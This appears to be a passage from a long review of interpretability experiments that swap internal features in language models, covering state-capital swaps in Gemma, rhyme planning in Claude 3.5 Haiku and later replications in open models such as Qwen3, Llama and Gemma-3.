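| Labelled, best of seven combinations | 72.8 | 77.8 | 41.7 | 18.9 |
| Labelled, all three groups together | 43.1 | 15.6 | 25.8 | 11.1 |
| Matched random, best of three draws | 0.7 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Influence-matched | 4.2 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

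The top row allowed seven combinations, the random control three draws, and the influence-matched control a single set. The second row is a fairer comparison because it also uses one set of features per pair. On states, the labelled features still succeed far more often, at 43.1 per cent against 4.2 per cent. On books, the gap shrinks to 15.6 per cent against 4.4 per cent, or 14 pairs against 4. The evidence that the labels pick out the right features is therefore much stronger for states than for the two smallest domains.

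Two of the published figures conflict with others. For states, the average random draw at the default strengths had a hit rate of 4.6 per cent, while the best of three draws is given as 0.7 per cent. The best of three cannot do worse than the average, so the 0.7 must come from a different scoring rule or a different set of outputs. If 4.6 is right, the best of three could reach at most 13.8 per cent before any search over strengths, which is still far below the rate for the labelled features. For products, the labelled features have a hit rate of 50.0 per cent in the influence-matched comparison and 41.7 elsewhere. The counts behind the 50.0 fit 90 pairs, not the stated 132, so that comparison probably covered only part of the set.

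With Facebook as the target, the researchers amplified the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential features at strengths of up to 200 and never got "Mark Zuckerberg". Only amplifying the full set of 67 features produced it. They suggest that low-influence features help to enable the answer or that the most influential ones are not specific to it. The second explanation seems likely for at least some features. A feature for "capital" can be very influential in every state's graph, but amplifying it does not favour one state over another.

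### Removing an answer is easier than replacing it

Random features were often as good as labelled ones at removing the old answer. At the default settings, the source state's capital disappeared in 92.8 per cent of labelled swaps and 83.4 per cent of random ones. In the other domains, random features removed the old answer more often than labelled ones did. For books, the rates were 88.1 and 64.4 per cent. The loss of the old answer is therefore weak evidence for a graph. However, the random swaps also amplified features twentyfold, so they don't show that inhibiting random features would have the same effect without the amplification.

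A stricter measure than the hit rate uses only the first token of the continuation. Birardi and Paulo call a redirection clean when the target's score rises, the source's score falls and the target ends up ahead. With the best combination for each pair, 34.9 per cent of state swaps met this standard, and 80 per cent of those were also hits. Swaps that were both clean and hits therefore made up about 28 per cent of all state pairs. The overall hit rate was 72.8 per cent, so most hits did not involve clean redirection. In some swaps, for instance, both scores fell, but the target's fell less.

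When the researchers swapped all three groups of state features, only 8.9 per cent of swaps were clean redirections, compared with 15.3 per cent for random features. The random figure benefited from three draws and a search over strengths, but the result still shows that a rise in the target's score at the first token is not enough to distinguish a meaningful swap from a disturbance that happens to raise that score.

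### Strengths that worked

When a swap failed at strength 20, the program tried seven strengths in ascending order, from 0.1 to 20, and stopped at the first that worked. If none did, it tried six more in the range where the model's output began to change most sharply. The successful strengths clustered around 2.4 (47 per cent of the search's labelled hits) and 6.9 (40 per cent). Birardi and Paulo attribute 93 per cent of the search's hits to the first stage, but neither value is in their published list of seven strengths, so the actual list must have been somewhat different. Because the search stops at the first success, the clusters are better evidence of the lowest strength that works than of the best one.

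They also checked whether the default strength had been too low. Strengths of 50, 100 and 200 produced no new hits on 80 pairs that had narrowly missed, and existing hits got worse as the strength rose. The successes at strengths near 2.4 are better evidence of how the model normally works than those at 20.

### Human and automatic groups on the Dallas graph

The Dallas graph is the only one in the study with a public, hand-labelled version, which has 22 features in five groups. Birardi and Paulo used it to compare human and automatic labels. They kept Texas as the target and took each of the other 49 states as a source, so a successful swap always produced "Austin". With a choice of combinations and strengths, swaps using the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of the 49 states, and swaps using the human groups succeeded for 38. When they shuffled the labels on the human features, so that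 the swaps used the wrong features, none succeeded.

The human groups did this with far fewer features than the automatic groups, an average of 4 per swap against 96.5, and at a typical strength of 2.0 against 4.1. The automatic method evidently finds useful features but includes many that the swap doesn't need. The comparison covers only the features put in, because the researchers used automatic groups for every source state. The two sets of features may also come from different transcoders. Neuronpedia's page for circuit-tracer, the library of Hanna and colleagues, shows the human graph under per-layer transcoders, while the study otherwise uses a CLT.

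In an early run, the researchers took the 21, 100 or 200 most influential Dallas features and had the program use the automatic labels to choose combinations from them. These sets succeeded for 63, 69 and 82 per cent of the source states, and the last figure matched the result for the automatic groups. When the researchers corrected the experiment by amplifying each set as a single block, the rates dropped to 6, 12 and 2 per cent. Many of the right features were already in the influence ranking, and the labels helped mainly by making it possible to exclude the unhelpful ones.

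The best-known pair, Texas and California, is also unusual. In Gemma, the graphs for Dallas and Oakland have more in common than those of about 93 per cent of state pairs, so swapping these two states is not a good guide to the average pair.

### How the swaps fail

Birardi and Paulo sort the failures into five types, and in the first three, changing the settings can often fix the swap. In severe overshoot, the strength is too high. At strength 20, the output of swaps towards Oklahoma typically began with "AddTagHelper", a programming term, and lowering the strength to 5 fixed 37 of 42. In field interference, one group of features disrupts another. A swap from Scout Finch to Huckleberry Finn amplified two large groups of features for parts of the character's name, and the model wrote "'s first novel" instead of "Mark Twain". Leaving out the character features fixed the swap.

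Feature-interaction noise occurs when many amplified features together drown out the target. Swapping from Indiana to Arkansas produced the meaningless "tonode" at strength 20 and "Little Rock" at strength 5. This seems to differ from overshoot only in the proposed cause.

Signal collapse is the opposite problem, in which the target loses its lead once the strength falls. For Vermont to Kansas, the target's best lead over the other capitals was 8.34 points at strength 20 but only 0.31 at strength 5, and none of the four strengths from 5 to 20 produced a hit.

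The same two states also illustrate a failure of feature specificity, where the features represent something close to the target concept instead of the concept itself. The swap made the model write "Kansas is Hutchinson". Hutchinson is in Kansas, but the capital is Topeka. Birardi and Paulo suspect that their supposed Kansas features represent cities in Kansas, in which case changing the injection strength would not help. The injection may instead have disturbed the part of the circuit that represents the request for a capital, as some of the injections in Claude 3.5 Haiku seem to have done. In either case, the swap changed the state, but the model failed to get from the state to its capital. A test that only checked for "something to do with Kansas" would have missed this failure.

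Swaps worked worst for paintings, out of the four domains. The answer is a first name such as "Claude" or "Pablo", which has many associations outside art, and the groups for the painter and the first name overlap. The transcoder also misses more of the computation here, with error nodes making up 17 per cent of the graph. In the influence-matched comparison, the labelled features succeeded on 9 of 56 pairs and the control on 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Birardi and Paulo's conference abstract therefore overstates the result for paintings when it says that the labelled groups steer the model as predicted in all four domains.

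The researchers are more cautious in the paper itself, where they do not claim to have identified the model's full mechanism. They did not compare their grouping method with other ways of clustering features. They suspect some misses come from building the graphs with attention frozen and then running the swaps with it free. All the questions are two-hop factual ones, and all the results come from one model, one CLT and English prompts. On a French prompt about opposites, the method failed to form sensible groups until they added a list of French function words.

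## A planned rhyme word replaced in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the state swaps, the model used the replaced concept almost immediately, to choose the next word. Lindsey and colleagues also replaced a concept that Claude 3.5 Haiku would not need until the end of a line of verse. They gave the model the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and a first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Taking the most likely token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They concluded that the model had candidates for the rhyme word, including "rabbit", before it began the second line, and that it wrote the line to end with one of them. The evidence for this couplet is good, but how often the model works this way is much less certain.

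### Planning and improvisation

A model that produces one token at a time could improvise rhyming verse, starting each line without regard for the rhyme and then picking a last word that both makes sense and rhymes. Or it could plan, selecting one or more candidate words before it starts the line and choosing the earlier words so that a candidate will fit at the end.

Improvisation and planning can both produce a good couplet, so the text alone can't show which one the model used. If the model improvises, features for the rhyme and the subject should combine at the last position to promote "rabbit", and changing a "rabbit" feature at the start of the line should have little effect. If it plans, features for the rhyme word should be active before the line begins, and replacing them should change both the last word and the words leading up to it. The effect on the earlier words matters because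 a model could have a rhyme word ready from the start without using it to write the rest of the line.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from "rabbit" and found an important part of it at the line break after "grab it", which the model treats as a separate token. They had expected to find improvisation. Features active on "it" activate features for rhymes in "eet", "it" or "et". At the line break, these activate features for "rabbit" and "habit", which feed "say rabbit" features at the position just before the rhyme word. The full graph also has features for the "ab" sound in "grab".

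In this example, the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the line break, which is the planning site. They seem to be the same features that are active when the model reads those words. The "rabbit" feature might be active because the first line mentions a carrot, but the rhyme better explains the "habit" feature, since "habit" has nothing to do with carrots. Only an intervention can show whether the next line depends on either feature.

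### Changing the last word

Lindsey and colleagues changed features at the line break in two settings. In one, the second line already read "His hunger was like a starving" and the model only had to finish it. In the other, the model wrote the whole second line, and they estimated how often each final word occurred from 500 samples per experiment. They give intervention strengths as multiples of a feature's maximum activation. For an injected feature, this is presumably its maximum in the text it was taken from. They inhibited features at −10 in every experiment except the first "green" one, where they used −15.

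| Change at the line break | Completions of "like a starving" | Final words when the model writes the whole line |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Inhibit "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Inhibit "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6%, bandit 3% | it 30%, gift 1%, bit 1% |
| Inhibit both, inject "green" (+15 in the first setting, +5 in the second) | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73%, sheen 3%, red 2% |
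| Inhibit the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21%, lamb 5% | blabber 5%, grabber 4%, bar 3% |
| Inhibit the "it" rhyme, inject an "ee" rhyme (+10) | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% | glee 14%, see 5%, be 3% |

With the start of the line fixed, inhibiting "rabbit" raised the probability of the other candidate, "habit", from 19 to 95 per cent, as one would expect from the graph. "Like a starving habit" makes little sense, and a model choosing its last word on the spot, for sense as well as rhyme, would probably have chosen a better word. When the researchers inhibited both candidates, no single completion had a probability above 7 per cent.

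The "green" feature came from another poem, where it played the same role as "rabbit" does here. It is active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. Before the intervention, "rabbit" and "habit" together had all of the probability to the nearest per cent, so "green" started near zero. Afterwards, the three most likely completions all ended in "green" and together had 41 per cent. In two of them the model added a noun before "green", as in "a starving gremlin green", which makes the colour fit a little better. The effect is clear, but it required the highest strengths used in these experiments, and more than half of the probability still went to other completions.

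The "green" feature already represents the word the researchers hoped to see, whereas the California features left the model to find the capital itself. The rhyme-sound experiment is closer to the state swap. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "it" sound with "ee", and the model produced "chimpanzee", although they had injected nothing about apes. The model had to find a word with the new sound for something that could plausibly be starving. When they only inhibited the old sound, the leading completions were still animals, such as "jaguar" and "cobra", but no longer rhymed.

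The "chimpanzee" result is good evidence that the rhyme sound helps to select the word. It is weaker evidence about when the model selects it, because an improvising model could store the sound at the line break and use it only at the last word. The "rabbit", "habit" and "green" experiments are more useful for separating planning from improvisation because they change particular words several positions before the model has to output them.

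### Moving the intervention from token to token

Lindsey and colleagues then repeated the "green" swap at each token position in turn, setting the "rabbit" and "habit" features negative and the "green" feature positive. They plotted the probability of "green" as the final word, which changed only when the swap was made at the line break.

Pushing the model towards "green" just before the rhyme word did nothing, which answers the objection that a strong enough push would make it write "green" wherever the push was applied. The result also counts against the improvisation hypothesis. If the model chose its rhyme at the last moment, that position should have been the most sensitive.

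The comparison between positions isn't entirely even. The injection of "green" was the same at every position, but the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the line break. At other positions there was nothing to remove, so setting those features negative only pushed the model's state away from two words it did not represent there.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) splits the result into three claims: that a single position is effective, that it is the line break, and that a plan is present there. The distinction is useful because a position can be effective merely by having a lot of influence on the output. Later positions in Claude 3.5 Haiku may draw heavily on the line break through attention. An injected word would then have its largest effect there even if the model doesn't normally store a rhyme word at that point. The position test alone can't rule this out.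 The evidence that a plan is present comes from the graph, where the candidate features were active at the line break before any intervention.

Jacopin also objects that the original study reports no steering strengths or baseline probabilities and relies on a hand-picked feature. The first two complaints are overstated, since the figures for the other interventions give the strengths and show that "green" started near zero. But they are fair for the position test, which the paper presents only as a plot with no stated strength. That test also covers only one poem and one injected word.

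### The words before the rhyme

To find out whether the candidate word affects the rest of the line, Lindsey and colleagues traced a second graph for "like" in "His hunger was like". The same "rabbit" features at the line break promote features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers inhibited the "rabbit" features at −10, the model finished the line with "a powerful habit" instead of writing "like". Judging by the plotted activations, the comparison features fell to zero while the "habit" features stayed close to normal.

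This is the study's most direct evidence that the model writes towards a rhyme word. The wording changed to suit the word that remained, since hunger can be compared to a rabbit's using "like" but can be called a habit without it. However, this is only one completion of one line, and the paper doesn't report the probability of "like" with and without the intervention.

The experiments in which the model wrote the whole line provide more data but messier results. "Rabbit" was only the third most common ending before any intervention, at 22 per cent. Inhibiting it reduced its share to 2 per cent, as predicted, but "habit" did not take its place. "Habit" fell from 34 to 26 per cent, a drop unlikely to be chance with 500 samples in each condition, while "it" rose from 34 to 44 per cent. A typical line was "So with his beak, he quickly nabbed it". "Habit" therefore replaces "rabbit" when the start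 of the line is fixed, and in the single completion about a powerful habit, but not across the sampled lines. The simplified graph also has no candidate for lines ending in "it", which make up a third of the baseline, and the study does not establish whether the model plans them.

Injecting "green" worked far better in this setting. At a third of the earlier strength, 73 per cent of lines ended in "green", compared with 41 per cent when the start of the line was fixed. This is probably because the model could choose earlier words that led up to "green", which is hard to use after "like a starving" but easy after "evaded the farmer, so youthful and". If the injected feature had only raised the probability of "green" at the last position, a weaker injection should not have done better.

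The injection may also have made "green" more likely throughout the line, with the model stopping once it had written the word. Some of the printed samples fit this explanation, because they mention the colour but end in other words, as in "delighted with the green leafy sheen" and "debating whether it was green or red". The feature evidently affects the subject of the line as well as its ending. The effect on the subject alone would not obviously put "green" last in nearly three quarters of lines, but the study has no control that separates the two effects, such as injecting a colour that the model has no reason to treat as a line ending.

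The interventions also changed how the lines begin, which the graph does not predict. With "rabbit" and "habit" both inhibited, all six printed lines start with a lower-case "de", in words such as "delighted", "debating" and "delicious". Most of the lines with "green" injected have similar lower-case openings, while the baseline lines start normally. The model chooses the first token of the next line at the line break, so a strong change there can easily disturb that choice as well as the planned rhyme. The lines are still mostly sensible.

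Changing the rhyme sound had a more diffuse effect on whole lines than on the last word alone. After the switch to "ee", the most common ending was "glee", at 14 per cent, and the listed "ee" endings totalled about 30 per cent. When the researchers only inhibited the "it" sound, the most common words were "blabber" and "grabber". Both keep the "ab" of "grab", which is consistent with the full graph having separate features for that sound.

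### "Rabbit" and "green" in 25 other poems

These experiments all use a single couplet. For a wider test, Lindsey and colleagues tried 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting the "rabbit" and "green" features. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. If they tried both words in every poem, that is 35 successes out of 50, which, given sampling error alone, is consistent with a true rate of about 56 to 81 per cent. They don't report results for the two words separately, and there is no matched random control.

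A control would matter less here than in the state swaps, because a random disturbance is very unlikely to make a poem end in "rabbit". The more important limitation is that the test measures injection rather than a full swap, since the paper does not mention inhibiting the word the model would otherwise have used. The success rate also covers only the last word, so it does not measure how well the rest of the line led up to it.

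The paper shows results for four of the poems and presents them all as successes. One begins "The silver moon casts its gentle light," and normally continues with a line ending in "night". With "green" injected, the second line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green." Another is about "a bot named Claude", whose responses "were never flawed". With "green" injected, the bot instead "tried to be helpful and green", and with "rabbit", it "loved to chat like a rabbit".

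None of the eight altered lines rhymes with its first line, although the purpose of planning a word was to make the lines rhyme. This would be expected if the rhyme affects only the early selection of candidates, and later steps use whichever candidate is present without checking it again. A model that chose its last word for the rhyme should not have ended a line with "green" after one ending in "light". However, the paper does not state the injection strength for this test, so a strong injection may have overwhelmed a check that normally operates.

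One example presented as a "rabbit" success doesn't contain the word. After "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall," the model wrote "Soft and slow like a timid hare." Either the researchers counted near-synonyms, in which case the rate for the exact word is below 70 per cent, or they included the example by mistake. Promoting only the token "rabbit" wouldn't explain "hare", so in this poem at least, the feature seems to have represented the animal rather than a particular word.

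### How often the model plans

The best-supported claim is that features at the line break can determine how the next line ends, which held in most of the 25 poems as well as in the original couplet. For the couplet, there is also good evidence that these features shape the words before the ending. The phrase "like a starving rabbit" changed to "a powerful habit", and "green" succeeded more often when the whole line was open. The printed lines from the other poems also suggest this, since "Lone white" and "hop and bounce like a" lead naturally to a rabbit, but these are selected examples.

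It is less clear whether the model normally writes verse this way. In a footnote, Lindsey and colleagues report finding planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the CLT may lack features for some planned words, so the graph can't show a plan that exists, or that the model may not always plan.

The 25-poem test does not help to choose between the two explanations. Researchers can inject a "green" feature whether or not the model had already planned a word, and a success shows that the later steps can use such a feature, not that they usually receive one. The two figures suggest that the injection often works where no plan is visible. If the 25 poems resembled the others, only about half would have had detectable planned-word features. Even if every injection in that half succeeded, it would account for only about 50 of the 70 percentage points.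 The other 20 would have to come from poems without detectable features. On the first explanation, those poems had hidden plans that the injection displaced; on the second, the model had not planned a word but could follow an injected one.

Lindsey and colleagues are not entirely consistent about how far the finding extends. The introduction to their paper describes the model as identifying possible rhyme words "before beginning to write each line". In the limitations section, they say that they show "a few specific examples in which planning appears to occur", and that they think it likely, but do not claim, that planning is more widespread. Their evidence supports the second, narrower statement. Results from other models don't establish how widespread planning is in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they vary with model size. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, could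 redirect rhymes in the larger Qwen3 models they tested, while Jacopin could not do so from the line break in much smaller models.

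## Planned-word swaps tried in open models

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, changing features at the line break changed the rhyme and some of the words leading up to it. Five later studies looked for a similar effect in open models. Researchers could change the rhyme in most of the larger models, but doing so at the line break clearly worked in only two. The researchers disagree about whether the models choose earlier words to suit the rhyme.

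### Reading a plan and changing it

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen define planning by two conditions. An internal representation must cause the model to produce a particular word or concept more than one token later (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to write a context that suits that word (backward planning). For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop the model from writing "Austin" later, which would meet the first condition. The representation would meet the second only if it also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

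Predicting a future word from the model's internal state with a probe (a small trained classifier) meets neither condition. A probe could predict the later outputs of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, although counting in twos needs no planning.

Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence introducing a new animal, and trained probes to predict which of four animals it would be from the model's state at the end of the prompt. The probe for Llama-3-8B did fairly well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, at most 1) of 0.6 to 0.7. They then replaced the state at that position, in every layer, with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models switched to that animal in fewer than 10 per cent of cases and usually kept the original one. The choice may still depend on other positions in the prompt, but the information the probe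 could read had little influence on it.

### Choosing an article for the next noun

Most of Hanna and Ameisen's evidence for planning comes from a much simpler task than verse. They used Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The models continued sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". If the model is going to say "accountant", the next word should be "an". Of the 458 nouns in the test, 105 take "an".

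The 14B model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it, while the 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a". On a similar task with numbers, the smaller models got the number of remaining animals right but produced phrases like "there are 1 dog", so their difficulty wasn't simply a failure to find the answer.

In the attribution graphs, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an". Where a model had chosen the correct article, the researchers set the features for the coming noun to zero, which made "an" less likely. Where it had chosen the wrong one, they set those features to five times their usual activation, which made "an" more likely. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models choose by default. As a control, the researchers intervened on the same number of random features active at the same position. Zeroing these occasionally made the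 choice worse, but boosting them did not improve it.

The noun features seem to promote "an" largely through the "say an" features, as the graph predicts, rather than directly. When the researchers changed the noun features while holding the model's other features fixed, the effects were much weaker.

These experiments turn a concept up or down without replacing it. A smaller test did swap concepts, using Chinese, which puts a measure word before a counted noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle". The researchers took ten sentences and swapped the features for the upcoming noun between them. The models then wrote the new noun's measure word in 20 to 52 per cent of cases, and the rate generally rose with model size. Holding other features fixed roughly halved the effect, so direct associations between nouns and their measure words probably explain part of it.

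Both conditions seem to hold in the article and measure-word tasks, at least in the larger models, but the noun is only one word ahead. Even over that distance, the result doesn't extend to every language. In Spanish, no model chose "la" over "el" in more than 60 per cent of the cases that needed it. The researchers found few features for the coming noun, and changing those had little effect.

### Rhymes fetched late in Qwen3

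In the couplet task, Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines and asked for the second. The 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. Its attribution graphs show little sign of planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the approaching line ending make the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve its rhyme sound.

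Interventions support this account. Boosting the features for an approaching line end made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two words early. Suppressing them cut the larger models' rhyming rate to below 20 per cent on couplets they had previously rhymed.

The researchers then swapped the rhyme at the end of the first line. They set its rhyme-sound features to −3 times their activation and injected those from a couplet with a different rhyme at 7 times their activation in that couplet. The 14B model rhymed with the new sound about 40 per cent of the time, a fairly high rate given that it rhymes only 60 per cent of the time without the swap. The first condition therefore holds in the 8B and 14B models.

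The words before the rhyme also changed more than random sampling would explain. To test whether the new words suited the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the altered lines, then had the model finish each line with the new rhyme features still active. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often from both, so the altered words set up the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The second condition therefore mostly fails, even at 14B.

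The 14B model may do some planning over a few words. Some of its graphs contain a feature for a word before the model writes it, such as "night" before "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features in fragments of children's stories, one line about a girl who saw a cat became "She saw a cat in the night". But only about 10 per cent of the 14B model's outputs contained the boosted word, made sense and had earlier words that prepared for it.

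### The last word or the line break

Changing the rhyme at the last word of the first line is weaker evidence of planning than changing it at the line break. The next line has to rhyme with that last word, so replacing its representation in the early layers is close to replacing the word in the prompt. A model that attended to that word only when producing the rhyme would respond the same way as one that had planned.

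Ma and Rui's *Where's the Plan?* (2026) compared the two positions in 14 models. They wrote five pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". While a model completed one line, they replaced its internal state at a chosen position with the state from the other line. This method, called activation patching, copies the whole state, so the experimenter doesn't have to select features or adjust their strengths. The paired words also have similar meanings, so a change of subject is less likely to explain a change of rhyme than when researchers inject "green".

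The table gives the percentage of completions that rhymed with the other line's last word when Ma and Rui patched every layer at one position. Each figure comes from 100 samples.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3-27B showed a large effect at the line break, while the other 13 models had rates between 0 and 7 per cent. The effect was much more common at the last word, where the rate in Qwen3 rose from 1 per cent in the smallest model to 76 per cent in the largest.

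In the early layers of Gemma-3-27B, patching one layer at a time has much effect only at the last word. Around layer 30 of 62, the effect there drops sharply while the effect at the line break rises, reaching 63 per cent at layer 33. This figure is rough because it comes from only five pairs of lines, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 48 to 78 per cent.

Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads, units within an attention layer that copy information between positions. When they changed only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break, 57 per cent of completions switched to the new rhyme. Changing random sets of heads had no effect. The graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku could not show such a step because attention was held fixed.

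Replacing the state at the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, possibly because information from the last word is copied to the line break but not used later. Probes alone would have been misleading here. In the largest model of each of the three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme word much better from the line break than from the first word of the new line.

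Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found much the same pattern with a different intervention. They subtracted the model's average state on lines ending in one rhyme from its average on lines ending in another, and added 1.5 times the difference to the state at a single position. They tested 23 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on 20 pairs of rhymes. The method worked at the last word in all of them, though less well in the models that were worst at rhyming. At the line break, the effect was pronounced only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

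Ma and Rui did not test Gemma-2-9B, so the two studies don't conflict. Together they suggest that size alone doesn't explain why the models differ, since a 9B model uses the line break and much larger Qwen and Llama models do not. Nobody has yet identified the relevant difference in architecture or training.

Even Gemma-3-27B doesn't depend entirely on the line break. The model still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues blocked later tokens from attending to the line break alone or to the last word alone. Blocking attention to both seriously impaired the rhyme.

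### A spike at a different position

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, followed the method of the Claude experiment most closely. Working with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, Jacopin suppressed one set of CLT features, injected another and varied the token position of the injection. "Prolepsis" is Jacopin's name for an early decision that later layers do not reverse.

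The prompts are four lines of verse with the last word missing. In the main example, the third line ends in "about". Jacopin suppressed features for that rhyme and injected one for "around", both at strength 10. This strength appears to be a multiple of the feature's direction, not of a measured activation. The probability of "around" rose from about 5 in 100 million to 46 per cent at the final token of the prompt, and stayed near the starting value at every other position.

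The swap therefore works at a single position, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but here that position is just before the rhyme word, not at the line break. Jacopin originally called the final token the planning site but corrected this in a July 2026 revision, adding that later experiments had found the line break inert in both models. The result fits improvisation better than planning.

The test also favours the final token. The strongest result with the larger of two Gemma dictionaries came from a feature for "black" in the model's last layer. No attention layers follow it, so a change at an earlier token cannot reach the position where the model predicts the next word, and injecting a feature like this one could work only at the final token.

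Most of the swaps barely raised the probability of the injected word. With the smaller Gemma dictionary, the effect was largest at the final token in 95 of 136 pairs, the 70 per cent that Jacopin reports. But in 98 of the 136 pairs, the word's probability stayed below one in a million, and it reached 10 per cent in only 9. It reached 10 per cent in 16 of 264 pairs with the larger dictionary and in 4 of 47 pairs in Llama.

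The two models seem to process the rhyme differently. In Gemma, the same layer-21 attention head responded most strongly to the swap with both dictionaries, whereas in Llama the most responsive head varied by prompt. Rhyme words appear in Llama's intermediate layers but fade before the output, while in Gemma they persist to the end. Jacopin suggests that Llama's 16 layers may be too few to sustain a choice and that Gemma's 26 are enough. The revised paper sensibly treats this as a hypothesis, because the models also differ in training and design and the attention result for Gemma comes from one prompt per dictionary.

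### Do the earlier words prepare for the rhyme?

Neither Ma and Rui nor Jacopin tested the second condition. Ma and Rui's prompts include the first three words of the second line, and Jacopin's include all but the last word. The main evidence that open models write towards a rhyme comes from Maar and colleagues, who conclude that planning is universal and begins in models as small as 1 billion parameters.

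The researchers took second lines that the models had written, removed the last word, and asked the model to supply it again without seeing the first line. If a model chooses a line's earlier words to suit a rhyme in "-ight", it should then supply a word like "night" more often than it would after lines written for other rhymes. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than this baseline. For steered lines, the models produced the new rhyme at close to the rate for ordinary lines. In one example, steering changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where "golden" makes "light" easier to guess.

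Hanna and Ameisen found little preparation of this kind, but in their test the model finished the line with the new rhyme still switched on, so it could produce that rhyme whether or not the earlier words helped. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which shows more directly what the earlier words contribute. Hanna and Ameisen may also have changed only part of the rhyme representation, because their rule for selecting features missed, by their own account, a fair number of the relevant ones. Using an average difference between states requires no such selection.

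The average difference has its own weakness, because it may include meaning as well as sound. Lines that end in "light" and "night" are often about light and darkness, so adding their average state could push the next line towards that subject. The line would then lead up to "light" because of its topic, not because the model was planning a rhyme. Maar and colleagues reduced this risk by replacing training sets in which one word dominated, but they could not remove it completely because rhyme families share some subjects as well as sounds.

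Maar and colleagues also tested articles by changing the answer to a question from, say, "elephant" to "whale". All 23 models then used "an" less and "a" more. This is compatible with Hanna and Ameisen's finding that the smallest Qwen3 models always chose "a", because Hanna and Ameisen counted correct choices, while Maar and colleagues looked for a shift in the right direction. Hanna and Ameisen also found features for the upcoming noun in models that usually got the article wrong.

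### The same couplet in Gemma-2-2B

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave Gemma-2-2B the start of the carrot couplet that Lindsey and colleagues had used. The instruction-tuned version completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." To count as evidence of planning, a feature had to promote a specific later word. Suppressing the feature early also had to change the next token and at least one other token before the later word, and remove the later word from the output. No feature met these requirements. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so the researchers concluded that the model was improvising.

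The same model does sometimes plan by this standard when it writes code. In one task it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which required the index 1 later in the line. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed a feature for "1" before that point, the model closed the bracket early instead of writing the comma that leads to the index, and the program failed its test. Across the 60 programming tasks they analysed, the model switched between planning and improvisation, sometimes from one token to the next.

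The graph for "habit" also contained features for speech sounds, but a sound feature may not promote any particular word strongly enough to meet their criterion. A model could carry a rhyme sound forward from the first line and still fail the test, so the studies of couplets used different definitions as well as different models.

| Study | Models | Units changed | Where changing the rhyme worked | Did earlier words prepare for it? |
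|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Sparse autoencoder features | Just before the rhyme | No |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Average difference between states | Last word; also line break in two models | Yes, to some extent in all |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Per-layer transcoder features | End of the first line, at 8B and 14B | Mostly no |
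| Jacopin | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B | CLT features | Just before the rhyme | Not tested |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Whole internal state | Last word in most; also line break in Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |

The negative results from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B show that the Claude result doesn't describe how language models write verse in general, but they are hard to call failed replications because these models are small and most larger ones don't use the line break either. In many models, researchers can redirect the rhyme before the second line begins, though usually by intervening at the word that sets it. The line break also has a special role in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. The evidence that earlier words prepare for the rhyme is mixed, and the most favourable results come from a method that may also change the subject.

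The main experiments in the larger models also changed a rhyme sound rather than a particular word, so they resemble the switch from "it" to "ee" in Claude more than the injection of "green". A closer replication would swap the features for two candidate words at the line break in Gemma-3-27B and check whether the whole line changed to fit the new word.

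## Operation, operand and language swapped in multilingual prompts

The state and rhyme swaps each changed one part of a circuit. Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and swapped the operation (finding the opposite), the operand ("small") and the language separately. The model gave the predicted kind of answer in all nine cases. This is good evidence that it uses some of the same features to answer the question in all three languages. However, two of the three swaps needed very high strengths, and all nine cases started from the same adjective.

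### Three parts of one question

The English prompt is 'The opposite of "small" is "', the French prompt is 'Le contraire de "petit" est "', and the Chinese prompt has the same meaning. Each ends with an opening quotation mark, so the next token should begin the answer. In the intervention experiments, the unaltered model answered "large" in English, "grand" in French and the word for "big" in Chinese.

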